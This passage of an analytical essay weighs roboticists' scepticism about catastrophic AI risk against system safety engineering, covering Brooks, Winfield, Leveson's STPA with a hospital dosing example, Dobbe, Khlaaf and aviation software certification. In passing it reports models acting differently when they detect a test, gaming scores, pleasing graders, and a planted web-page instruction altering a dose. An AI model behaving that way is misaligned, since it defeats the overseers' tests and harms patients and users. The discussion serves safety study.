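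Both sides cite the history of nuclear energy, though neither example shows which course AI will follow. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. One of Brooks's readers countered with fusion power. Physicists in the 1950s largely understood fusion and had already exploded a hydrogen bomb, and everyone was sure that reactors would follow.

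The complaint about magic has also lost some of its force since 2017, when people could only imagine superintelligence. Researchers can now test specific claims about deception or self-preservation on existing models, and some of those claims have failed. The complaint is still fair when someone concludes from a test result alone that a machine will be all-powerful.

### Grumpy machines first

Brooks's third argument against catastrophe is that dangerous machines would not take anyone by surprise. Science fiction films tend to add one new thing to a world that is otherwise unchanged. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is nearly indistinguishable from a human. Real technologies arrive gradually and alongside others. Long before a machine wanted to get rid of people, Brooks writes, there would be less intelligent machines that were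 merely belligerent, preceded by "the really grumpy machines" and, earlier still, by annoying or arrogant ones. People would adjust both the machines and the world around them as these appeared. He allows that there may be challenges but says they would not be sudden.

The argument has persuaded at least one person who signed a statement warning of AI risk. The statement, a single sentence published in 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Schneier explains why he signed it. He thought AI belonged with those risks but did not expect it to cause extinction. He quotes Brooks on the grumpy machines and expects to see any new security risks "coming long before they get here". He ends by resolving not to sign group statements in future.

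Brooks's sequence ranks machines by how hostile they are, so it applies better to malevolent machines than to misaligned ones. A machine with the wrong goal could be pleasant at every stage. If premise 3 is right, a capable machine has a reason to behave well as long as people can still correct it. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which suggests that this worry is more than theoretical.

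On the other hand, milder failures have come first, much as Brooks predicted. Researchers have caught models breaking promises and gaming their scores while the stakes were low. People can adapt if the first clear warning comes early enough for them to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and put it in place before the first irreversible failure. Brooks expects them to have decades because he expects machines to spread slowly. His argument about gradual arrival shows only that milder failures come before irreversible ones, so his case that people will have time to adapt is no stronger than that forecast.

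Russell uses an asteroid to illustrate a gap that looks long but may not be. If astronomers found one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of information technology, doubted that the gap would be long. He thought that people could counter the risks of current AI as those risks developed, but that threats from future AI "might materialise much more suddenly". His comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of responses to the statement that Schneier signed.

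Gradual arrival is also no protection against the passive route to loss of control, since that route consists of people adapting to machines.

### Horses without theorems

The unnamed proponent whom Brooks quotes on paperclips also wants research into mathematical proofs that AI systems share human goals. Brooks calls this "a vain hope". He says large teams working for years cannot prove that hackers will never break into a 1,000-line program, so nobody will prove very much about a large AI system. In the essay's most quoted remark, he says people lived and worked for thousands of years with horses, which have desires of their own and superhuman strength, and "we had not a single theorem about horses. Still don't!"

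Brooks was a little too pessimistic about small programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. But the proof took years and assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, and a large AI model has no comparable specification.

The horse is a good counterexample to the claim that only a proof can make a powerful agent safe. People managed horses with fences, bridles, selective breeding and long, often painful experience. They could rely on experience because a kick injures one person at a time and leaves everyone else free to learn from it. Horses also do not pass on to one another what they learn about riders.

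Another weakness of the comparison is that people were more intelligent than horses, which they rode even though horses are far stronger. Russell uses chimpanzees as his example instead. He writes that they and many other species survive only because people allow it. Horses had no say when tractors and cars replaced them and their numbers collapsed.

### What engineers said in public

In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was an existential threat to humanity and called for regulation (Scharping 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*). Two days later, three people from robotics answered him on stage at MIT. Axios quotes them in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

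Brooks suggested regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas instead. He said that people who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", while he and his colleagues knew how hard it was to make anything work as a product. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, worried more about people needlessly stoking fears of a dystopian future. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology."

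Brooks's remark about who issues the warnings was already wrong in 2017, because Russell had been issuing them for three years. Russell also lists Turing, Wiener, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who had expressed concern. Brooks's remark about products is stronger, but it concerns timing. He made a similar point to the writer Martin Ford, saying he was not worried about superintelligence arriving in the near future because no machine could yet match even an insect. Brady's confidence may well be justified for warehouse robots, but the dispute is about the word "always", and he gave no reason for it.

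The other report is Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, an article for Fortune that presents five people who thought the worries overblown. Despite the title, it identifies none of them as a roboticist. David Autor is an economist and wrote about jobs. Deborah Johnson, who teaches applied ethics, wrote about who is responsible for what drones do. Only the other three addressed the fear that machines will escape human control:

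- Jeff Hawkins, who founded the machine intelligence company Numenta, wrote that there was "no existential threat" in the coming decades and that people could easily change direction if one appeared.
- Eric Horvitz, then a managing director at Microsoft Research, did not expect people to lose control of AI, because he expected them to be proactive about how they put it to use.
- Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, found computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. He was more worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations.

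Hawkins was already relying on the idea that AI would arrive gradually two years before Brooks put it in writing. Horvitz's answer depends on people doing the work, which few of those who warn about AI would dispute. Littman rejected the idea of a malevolent machine, and his power grid example is close to Wiener's bottle factory, since both involve a fast system doing damage before anyone can step in.

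### Other roboticists, other reasons

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, reaches a similar conclusion to Brooks by arguing from probability. In a 2014 passage quoted by Shermer (2017), Winfield lists five conditions that would all have to be met. People would have to build an AI equal to a human; the AI would have to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources; and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable".

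How improbable the outcome is depends on the probability of each step. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance. At 50% a step, the chance is about 3%, and at 80% it is about 33%. The later steps also become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, because a superintelligence is presumably harder to shut down than a less capable machine. The chain describes only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out a system that never rewrites itself but that people have come to depend on. Aviation engineers have to meet a numerical safety target to get an aircraft approved, so calling a crash improbable would not be enough.

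Winfield (2014) also argues, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, that dwelling on one remote possibility makes it seem likely. He asks readers to imagine that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within a century, and he then describes the nightmares that might follow. Readers, he argues, would soon want to halt the research and forget about climate change. However, hardly anyone is trying to build a faster-than-light engine, and known physics appears to forbid it. Russell made much the same reply to a comparison between AI risk and overpopulation on Mars, pointing out that people are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable.

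Winfield's alternative to fear is more specific than anything in Brooks's essay. In a 2017 debate statement, published on Robohub as *Does AI pose a threat to society?*, he called out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" and asked for "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering". He had helped to draft a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and was leading work on another that would make it possible to find out why a robot took a particular decision. He also wanted driverless cars to have their own regulator and accident investigators, as aircraft do. Someone who shares Russell's worries could support all of these measures. The disagreement is over whether such methods would be enough for a machine that works against them.

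Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity* that fear of machines surpassing people distracts from something more important, which he calls multiplicity, where diverse groups of people and machines solve problems together. He draws on a result from machine learning. Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he explains that, on complex problems with noisy data, a group of decision trees outperforms any single tree if the trees are diverse enough.

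The mathematics supports him up to a point, since diversity is a reason to keep people involved but not to put them in charge. Suppose a machine and a person both estimate some quantity, their errors are unrelated, and the person's squared error averages 9 against the machine's 1. Giving the machine nine tenths of the weight and the person one tenth lowers the average squared error to 0.9, so the person helps despite being a much worse estimator. But the person's share of the weight shrinks further as the machine improves. If the two had equal weight, the average squared error would be 2.5, which is worse than the machine's alone.

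Goldberg also argues in *Multiplicity* that AI is one of many dimensions of intelligence rather than a separate and superior form. Russell had already answered a version of this idea from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so neither species is ahead on every dimension, but that this has not helped the chimpanzees. Goldberg also told Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that stories of artificial creatures running amok go back through Frankenstein and the golem to the ancient world. That history may explain why the fear spreads so easily, but it does not show whether the fear is justified. In a 2020 interview with the Rotman School of Management, Goldberg simply called the idea of superintelligence dominating people "science fiction".

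Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, is the bluntest of them and in some ways the most worried about AI. In the Science Media Centre's 2023 collection he said that AI poses many dangers but that there is "no existential threat or any evidence for one". While Brooks plays down AI because it can do so little, Sharkey complains that police forces, courts and employers already use inaccurate and prejudiced systems, and that looking for risks that may never exist distracts from regulating them. He could be right about the priorities even if the distant risk is real. The lack of evidence is less reassuring when the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, although he is entitled to ask for evidence of anything less severe.

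Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics and AI at the University of Surrey, responded to the same statement without rejecting it. He read it as a warning about malicious or neglectful use of AI, such as designing chemical weapons with medical AI, and thought an AI takeover was unlikely with the technology of the time.

### Keeping language models boxed in

In March 2025 Brooks published five technology predictions for 2026 to 2035. One was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would need a lot of surrounding mechanism "to keep them boxed in". He added that for most applications nobody had invented the mechanism yet, and that this was where "the arms races" would occur.

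Brooks's explanation in his January 2026 scorecard is mostly about made-up facts. He writes that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a model invented. When Brooks asked ChatGPT how to adapt some software to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. He concludes that companies cannot release these models straight from training, and that constraining them helps but more training does not necessarily. He says the companies that "can control their LLMs" will have a usable product.

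This is a substantial concession, because it implies that developers of the most widely used AI systems cannot rely on training to make them behave. Control has to come from outside the model, and many of the tools for that do not yet exist. In 2017 Brooks attributed bad behaviour by software, such as advertising an airline ticket to a customer who had already bought it, to poorly designed evaluation functions. Nine years later he describes a general problem with the technology.

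Brooks does not concede premise 3. While he was at Rethink Robotics, his second robot company, The Robot Report quoted him as saying that "None of our AI systems have any intentionality", and nothing in the scorecard suggests that he has changed his mind. His box is meant to catch mistakes, not to contain a system that is trying to escape. The prediction also fits his earlier views better than it might seem, because annoying machines arrived first and people began building guard rails, as he had said they would.

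Brooks argued in 2017 that a machine able to subvert society would have to understand people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he still expects no robot before 2050 to have any real idea of people "in the way that a six year old understands humans", so on his forecast nobody need fear deliberate subversion for decades. But he also says that language models without good controls can be dangerous now, and they evidently do not need that understanding to do harm. His 2017 argument therefore does not rule out harm of this kind, and how much harm the models could do depends on what people connect them to.

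## The system safety reply: safety belongs to the whole system

A system safety engineer would agree with Brooks that control has to come from outside the model, but would add that someone has to learn of the model's errors in time and have the authority to act on them. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that American aerospace engineers founded system safety in the 1950s while building intercontinental ballistic missiles. She has spent much of her career adapting it to systems that software controls. On her view, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. If so, engineers can't tell whether an AI model is safe without knowing what it is connected to, just as they couldn't with a valve.

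### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events that begin with something breaking. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments injure somebody. A designer can interrupt the chain with a thicker wall or a protective screen. If the failures are random and independent, an analyst can also multiply their probabilities to estimate how often the whole chain will occur.

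Software does not fit this picture, because it does not wear out. It follows its instructions even when they are wrong for the situation. Leveson therefore proposes a different accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a part has broken, but working parts can also be dangerous in combination. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars that were disabled on Washington State ferries because the ferry's motion triggered their anti-theft device, which reacted to any movement while the engine was off.

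Leveson counts anything that enforces a limit as a controller, including pilots, managers and regulators. Each relies on a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. A thermostat's model is little more than the latest temperature reading, while a regulator's might be a stack of inspection reports. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the actual state of what is being controlled.

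NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander that way in December 1999. The lander was to slow its final descent with rocket engines and cut them as soon as it touched down, because running them on the ground could damage it. Sensors on the legs would detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the people who wrote the requirements may have left it out because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, that would have sent the lander into the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

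The sensors, the software and the engines all worked as specified. The explanation is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had little doubt about this explanation but could not rule out other causes, according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board called the decision to do without descent data defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider programme, presumably because later missions needed to learn from a failure.

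The board also described the conditions in which people made these decisions. The team had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder. Much of the contractor's development staff worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas depended on a single person. In Leveson's model, these conditions are part of the accident rather than background to it, as they would be in a chain-of-events account. Managers and reviewers are controllers too, and those on this project had too little time to notice what was missing.

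One detail in the report weakens Leveson's case against older methods. After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL had more than 50 senior experts draw up a fault tree, a traditional technique that works backwards from a loss to the failures that could cause it. The tree included a false touchdown signal, which is the kind of cause that Leveson and Thomas write analysis by parts "cannot identify". The experts stopped worrying about it because of what the contractor told them about the software's design and testing. The case still supports Leveson's account of accidents, because the people in charge trusted a wrong description of the software and so had a faulty process model.

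Leveson is equally critical of numerical estimates of risk. Her 2024 slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, cite two evaluations in which the results of such assessments varied by three to four orders of magnitude. She adds that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing that it could not happen. This is weak evidence, since a person who studies accidents mostly sees the assessments that failed. A case in the handbook is stronger evidence. A manufacturer calculated that the cells of an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the calculated rate, two such events would be expected in about 20 million flight hours.

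Leveson starts from a list of states that the system must never enter, then works out what could put it there. Because this approach needs no probabilities, it is attractive for catastrophic AI risk, where even the wording of a survey question changes the estimates.

### STPA in a hospital

STPA is the method she built on this model. Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to read patients' records and recommend doses of an antibiotic. The kidneys remove the drug from the blood, and too much of it is poisonous. A doctor approves each recommendation and a nurse gives the dose.

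The analyst first lists losses and hazards. The loss is a patient's death or injury, and the two hazards are too much of the drug in the patient's blood and too little to treat the infection. "The assistant makes a mistake" is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes an analyst overlook others. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, for example that the level of the drug must stay below a stated limit.

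In the second step the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. Hospital managers decide which drugs the assistant may advise on. Doctors instruct nurses, nurses treat patients, and the laboratory reports blood tests. Drawing the diagram can already reveal gaps. For instance, the laboratory may send results to the patient's record, but nothing prompts the assistant to check the record again. The diagram "does not assume obedience", in the words of the handbook. An arrow from doctor to nurse means only that the doctor can give an instruction, and in later steps the team examines what happens if the nurse does not follow it.

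The assistant's place in this diagram is unclear. Formally it only advises, because the doctor has the authority. But if doctors on a busy ward approve every recommendation in two seconds, the assistant in effect sets the dose. It is therefore safer for the analysis to treat the recommendation as a control action, STPA's term for an instruction from a controller.

The third step is to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

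| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The assistant does not recommend a lower dose when a patient's kidneys are failing | Too much |
| An action is dangerous in the circumstances | The assistant recommends an adult dose for a small child | Too much |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant recommends the next dose before the blood test that should determine it | Too much or too little |
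| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant ends a seven-day course on day three because the fever has gone | Too little |

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that there is no fifth. Their claim doesn't cover the entries under each category, and a team could easily fill in the table without anyone thinking of small children.

Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might occur. Take the patient whose kidneys are failing. At a constant dose, the average level of the drug in the blood settles at

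level = dose per hour / volume of blood cleared per hour

A patient who gets 10 milligrams of a drug an hour and clears 5 litres an hour settles at a concentration of 2 milligrams per litre. If her kidneys slow to 2.5 litres an hour, the same dose produces 4. If the assistant recommends a dose on Thursday using a kidney test from Monday, before her kidneys slowed, it will recommend a dose that was right on Monday but is now toxic. The assistant would still get full marks on a benchmark of dosing questions, because each question supplies the correct kidney function.

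Analysts using STPA also look for scenarios in which the controller is right but the patient is still harmed. The assistant might recommend a lower dose, but the doctor might dismiss it because the last thirty warnings were trivial. Or the doctor might agree, but the nurse uses a syringe that a colleague filled with the original dose an hour earlier.

The scenarios lead to three requirements: the assistant must not recommend a dose when the last kidney test is more than a day old, the laboratory must phone the ward about a sudden change, and someone must track how often doctors override warnings and why. None involves retraining the model. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the first, and the other two are rules for staff.

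This last step depends heavily on the imagination of the people doing it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps. Leveson's slides report that hundreds of comparisons with older methods all favoured STPA and that more than 80% of the car industry uses it. Both figures come from STPA's inventor, and such uniform results raise the question of who made the comparisons. The industry's use of STPA is better evidence, since carmakers would have little reason to keep paying for an analysis that found nothing.

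Everyone agrees what the hazards are in the hospital, and a blood test can detect them. Researchers who have begun to apply STPA to loss of control have a harder job because they must define a hazard that nobody has observed yet.

### Dobbe's answer to the International AI Safety Report

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report. Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and works at Delft University of Technology, responded within days with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). The paper draws heavily on Leveson's work, but its conclusions about AI are Dobbe's own. Leveson does not appear to have published a position on catastrophic AI risk. In her 2024 slides, she mentions machine learning only as a technology to which researchers are extending STPA.

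Dobbe's main complaint is that the experts mistake reliability for safety. They report, for example, that no current method can reliably prevent a model from producing even overtly unsafe outputs. He objects that the model is one component of a system, and that a component's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for the system's safety.

To show that it is not sufficient, he points to facial recognition. In malicious hands, a system that identifies people more accurately only makes them easier to persecute. This example is consistent with the safety report, which lists malicious use as one of its three categories of risk. The Mars lander is a better example because nobody involved meant any harm.

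The risk argument already separates reliability from safety, because premise 2 is about machines that competently pursue the wrong objective. So Dobbe's objection applies less to people who worry about misaligned machines than to developers, who test their products by counting how often a model gives a bad answer.

His example of safety without reliability is weather forecasting in aviation. Forecasts are often wrong, but pilots get fresh measurements in flight and train for sudden changes. If a forecast is badly wrong on one flight in 20, and crews fail to cope with unexpected weather one time in 10,000, then a bad forecast leads to harm on one flight in 200,000. That is far lower than either failure rate alone.

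The multiplication works only if a bad forecast does not make the crew worse at coping. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a doctor who has seen the assistant get 500 doses right will probably check the next one less carefully. The safeguard therefore weakens as the model becomes more reliable. Dobbe's argument still holds, because a system safety engineer would count the doctor's growing trust as part of the system. But it means the hospital has to test whether the doctor will catch the model's errors.

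Dobbe next argues that nobody can build safety into a model alone. The safety report's glossary describes a system as one or more AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, but leaves out the users. Remedies such as training staff, changing a procedure or forbidding a use then fall outside the system that engineers are supposed to make safe. He also objects to the report's talk of unintended harm from malfunctions. In his view, once developers know how a product tends to fail, the harm is foreseeable, whatever the user intended, and preventing it is the developers' job.

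In an earlier work, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) lists four things any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and lost their homes. The system could trigger action against a family, but it relied on illegitimate information and had no safeguards and no model of how an accusation would affect the family. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but it would not have given those it still accused a way to get the decision reversed.

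Frontier AI developers have trouble meeting the same four conditions. They can act, by retraining or withdrawing an AI model, but their observations are less dependable because some models behave differently when they detect a test. They also have only a poor model of the process, since the safety report itself acknowledges that they understand little of how their systems work inside. Dobbe does not apply the conditions to these developers, but someone worried about loss of control could use the argument almost unchanged.

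The model's own safety still matters, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can build a system around it. The developer has no say over the staff, filters or procedures in those systems. If the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so in every one of them. The developer therefore has to make the model itself as harmless as possible or not publish it. Dobbe could reply that the decision to publish is also a control action, and probably the most important one.

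### The curse of flexibility

Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so its makers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they add a patch rather than rethink the design. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. The limit on software is what people can understand, and the worst problems arise when nobody understands what it should or should not do.

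Dobbe considers generative AI the epitome of the curse for two reasons. Nobody can inspect a large model and see what it will do, and companies sell such models as a foundation on which others build products, which separates the people who made the software from those who know the hospital ward or power station where it will run.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of functions. A tool with 5 functions has 10 pairs that might interact badly, which a team could examine in a week, but a tool with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs. A general-purpose model has no list of functions to pair up. The hospital could complete its analysis because the assistant did one thing. If the same assistant also wrote discharge letters, searched the web and ordered supplies, the team would have to consider whether an instruction hidden in a web page could change somebody's dose.

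Dobbe concludes in a heading that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but the text below it is milder. He asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes", because a more general system has to work in more complicated settings, each with its own hazards. He writes that for many safety-critical settings, the logical conclusion may be to avoid general-purpose AI altogether and build something simpler.

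Dobbe barely discusses extinction. The large-scale dangers that concern him are climate change, inequality and the power of technology billionaires over democratic politics. But he is more restrictive about deployment than many of the people whose framing he criticises. A developer who sincerely believes in catastrophic risk might test a model for signs of deception, find none and sell it to a hospital. Dobbe would stop the sale, because he thinks tests that did not include the hospital could not have shown that the model was safe there.

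One objection, based on his own premises, is that "oxymoron" is too strong if hospitals can handle the same problem in people. Doctors and nurses are also general-purpose components that nobody can inspect and that often make mistakes. Hospitals manage this with licences, checklists, second signatures and limits on working hours. In system safety, such controls are how a system can be safe when its parts are unreliable.

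Dobbe could answer that hospitals have centuries of experience with human error and almost none with the errors of general models. Human errors are also more varied, since two nurses rarely make the same slip on the same day. Copies of a model may give the same wrong dose in every hospital that uses it, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. This is a strong reply, but it supports independent checks and slow introduction rather than permanent exclusion. It also leaves out the harm to patients if a general model kept off the ward would have caught dosing errors that a simpler tool misses.

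A more basic limit of his restriction, for catastrophic risk, is that it governs only where people choose to use a model. A rule that keeps general-purpose AI out of power stations does not stop a model with internet access from helping someone attack a power station, and it does not apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

### Whether extinction talk lowers the standard

Heidy Khlaaf makes the sharper accusation that talk of existential risk is a distraction and does practical damage. She worked on the assurance of safety-critical software, including in the nuclear industry, before joining the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she and two colleagues argue that the debate about dangerous uses of AI has concentrated on whether a model might help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons,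 and has neglected AI's current use in military surveillance and targeting.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones of their own. Nuclear and defence engineers work to agreed limits on acceptable risk to human life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies use speculative existential dangers and a supposed arms race to justify setting their own limits, and that armed forces therefore adopt AI that would fail the older tests.

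The usual reply is that people can worry about two things at once, and some evidence supports this. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

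That answers the simplest version of the charge, that the public has a fixed amount of attention, but not Khlaaf's main point, which is about institutions. A ministry with one team of evaluators may well spend its year testing whether AI models help people make bioweapons and never measure how often a targeting system picks out the wrong building. Passing the first test is no evidence that a system would pass the second. But the risk isn't necessarily small because companies use it for their own ends. A company could exaggerate the risk of extinction to look important and still be building something dangerous. Khlaaf's remedy, holding AI to the thresholds that apply to other safety-critical systems, would make sense whether the risk is large or small.

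*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes a milder version of the complaint. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who do safety work for other reasons, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures in general. To find out what the field works on, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers up to 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. Screening left 383.

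Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk each addressed and found eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system misreads blurred images, mislabelled data or unusual cases. A lack of monitoring came next. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. The few papers directly about existential risk also fall under this type. The two researchers conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of engineering safety, and they say they do not want to diminish work on existential risk.

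The ranking partly reflects how they searched. "Robust" was one of their three safety keywords, and many papers on noisy data contain it. Researchers who worry about loss of control often publish first as preprints or on online forums, which the database search left out. Papers on misaligned goals were counted under a lack of control enforcement, a more common type, so some of these researchers' work is not visible as a separate category. The search also ended before most research on AI agents built from language models existed.

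The result is more useful as support for Dobbe. Handling noise and outliers well is a matter of component reliability, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this work to reliability engineering. If component reliability is the most common topic in peer-reviewed AI safety research, much of the field has been studying something Leveson would not call safety.

### Requirements for a literal-minded machine

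AI researchers call tricks like the cleaning robot's "specification gaming" because the machine satisfies the letter of its objective while defeating the purpose. Engineers who write requirements for drones and autonomous vehicles face the same problem. They can't count on the machine to interpret a requirement helpfully, so they look for the stupidest or most inconvenient way it could meet each one.

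A delivery robot that must stay two metres away from pedestrians can comply by never leaving the depot. If the engineers add a time limit for deliveries, the robot can meet both requirements by driving in the road. If they ban the road, the robot may block a narrow pavement while it waits for people to pass, forcing a wheelchair user into the traffic. Because no list of rules covers every street, experienced engineers at some point stop adding rules and change the system around the robot. They limit it to streets they have surveyed, cap its speed with a separate device, ask someone outside the design team to challenge their assumptions, and keep collecting reports once it is in service.

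In the comparison so far, the two fields have the same problem under different names, and safety engineers have worked on it longer. The similarity weakens when a system learns its behaviour in training. A careful reader can find the delivery robot's faults because they are gaps in a document. Nobody wrote a requirement that OpenAI's o3 should please its grader, so no review of its specifications would have found one. Leveson's method also relies on levels, with each controller constraining the one below. Engineers cannot yet identify levels inside a neural network at which to impose such constraints, so they can only place constraints around the model as a whole.

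Safety engineers who assume their existing frameworks will apply to AI unchanged underestimate this difference, and some of them do not accept that AI risk is a serious problem. AI safety researchers tend to make the opposite mistake. They are right that hazard analysis will not tell them what a model is trying to do, but they also neglect the rest of safety engineering. A company does not need to understand a neural network to decide in advance what evidence it requires before a release, name a person who can stop one, or protect an engineer who objects under commercial pressure. A nuclear regulator, for example, would not license a reactor based only on the company's own tests and published safety policy.

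## Aviation and driving specialists on the danger of unreliable machines

Aviation regulators, like nuclear ones, want to know how a manufacturer designed a system as well as how it did in tests, a practice they learned from accidents. Missy Cummings, who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, flew US Navy jets while computers were taking over the controls. The stick in her first jet moved the control surfaces directly, while the stick in the F-18 sent a signal to a computer, which moved them. She says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that one person a month died on average during her three years on F-18s, and she attributes all of those deaths to problems between the pilot and the machine.

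Specialists in avionics and vehicle safety tend to have stories like this, and the stories rarely involve clever machines. A sensor sticks, a display confuses the crew, or a program meets a situation that nobody planned for. Someone who has spent a career on such failures will naturally worry more about a machine that does its job badly than about the machine in premise 1, which outperforms people at most tasks. These specialists are also hard to impress, because a system that works 99 times in 100 can do well in a demonstration but is far too unreliable to be an autopilot.

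### How aircraft software gets approved

Engineers list the ways each aircraft system could fail and identify the worst result of each failure. That result determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly they must develop the software.

| Severity | Worst result | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
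| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The billion in the top row comes from a fairly rough calculation. When regulators chose it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million flight hours for all the systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

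Engineers can calculate such failure rates for hardware, because parts wear out at a speed they can measure and two separate pumps rarely fail together. They do not calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, they follow the process in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software. It sets 71 objectives for level A, the most critical software, and 26 for level D. Developers must trace each requirement to design, code and tests. Reviewers also trace the code back to the requirements, and treat code that serves none as an error.

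The tests also have to check the logic. Suppose the software may open the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse. Level A requires at least three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false while the other is true, to show that either condition can block the action alone.

Software that learns from examples fits this scheme badly. In a camera system that has to find the runway in rain, the code that runs the neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single photograph might exercise every line. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can point to the ones that deal with rain. Tests could cover all the code without revealing that the system sometimes mistakes a motorway for a runway.

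### Where regulators stand in 2026

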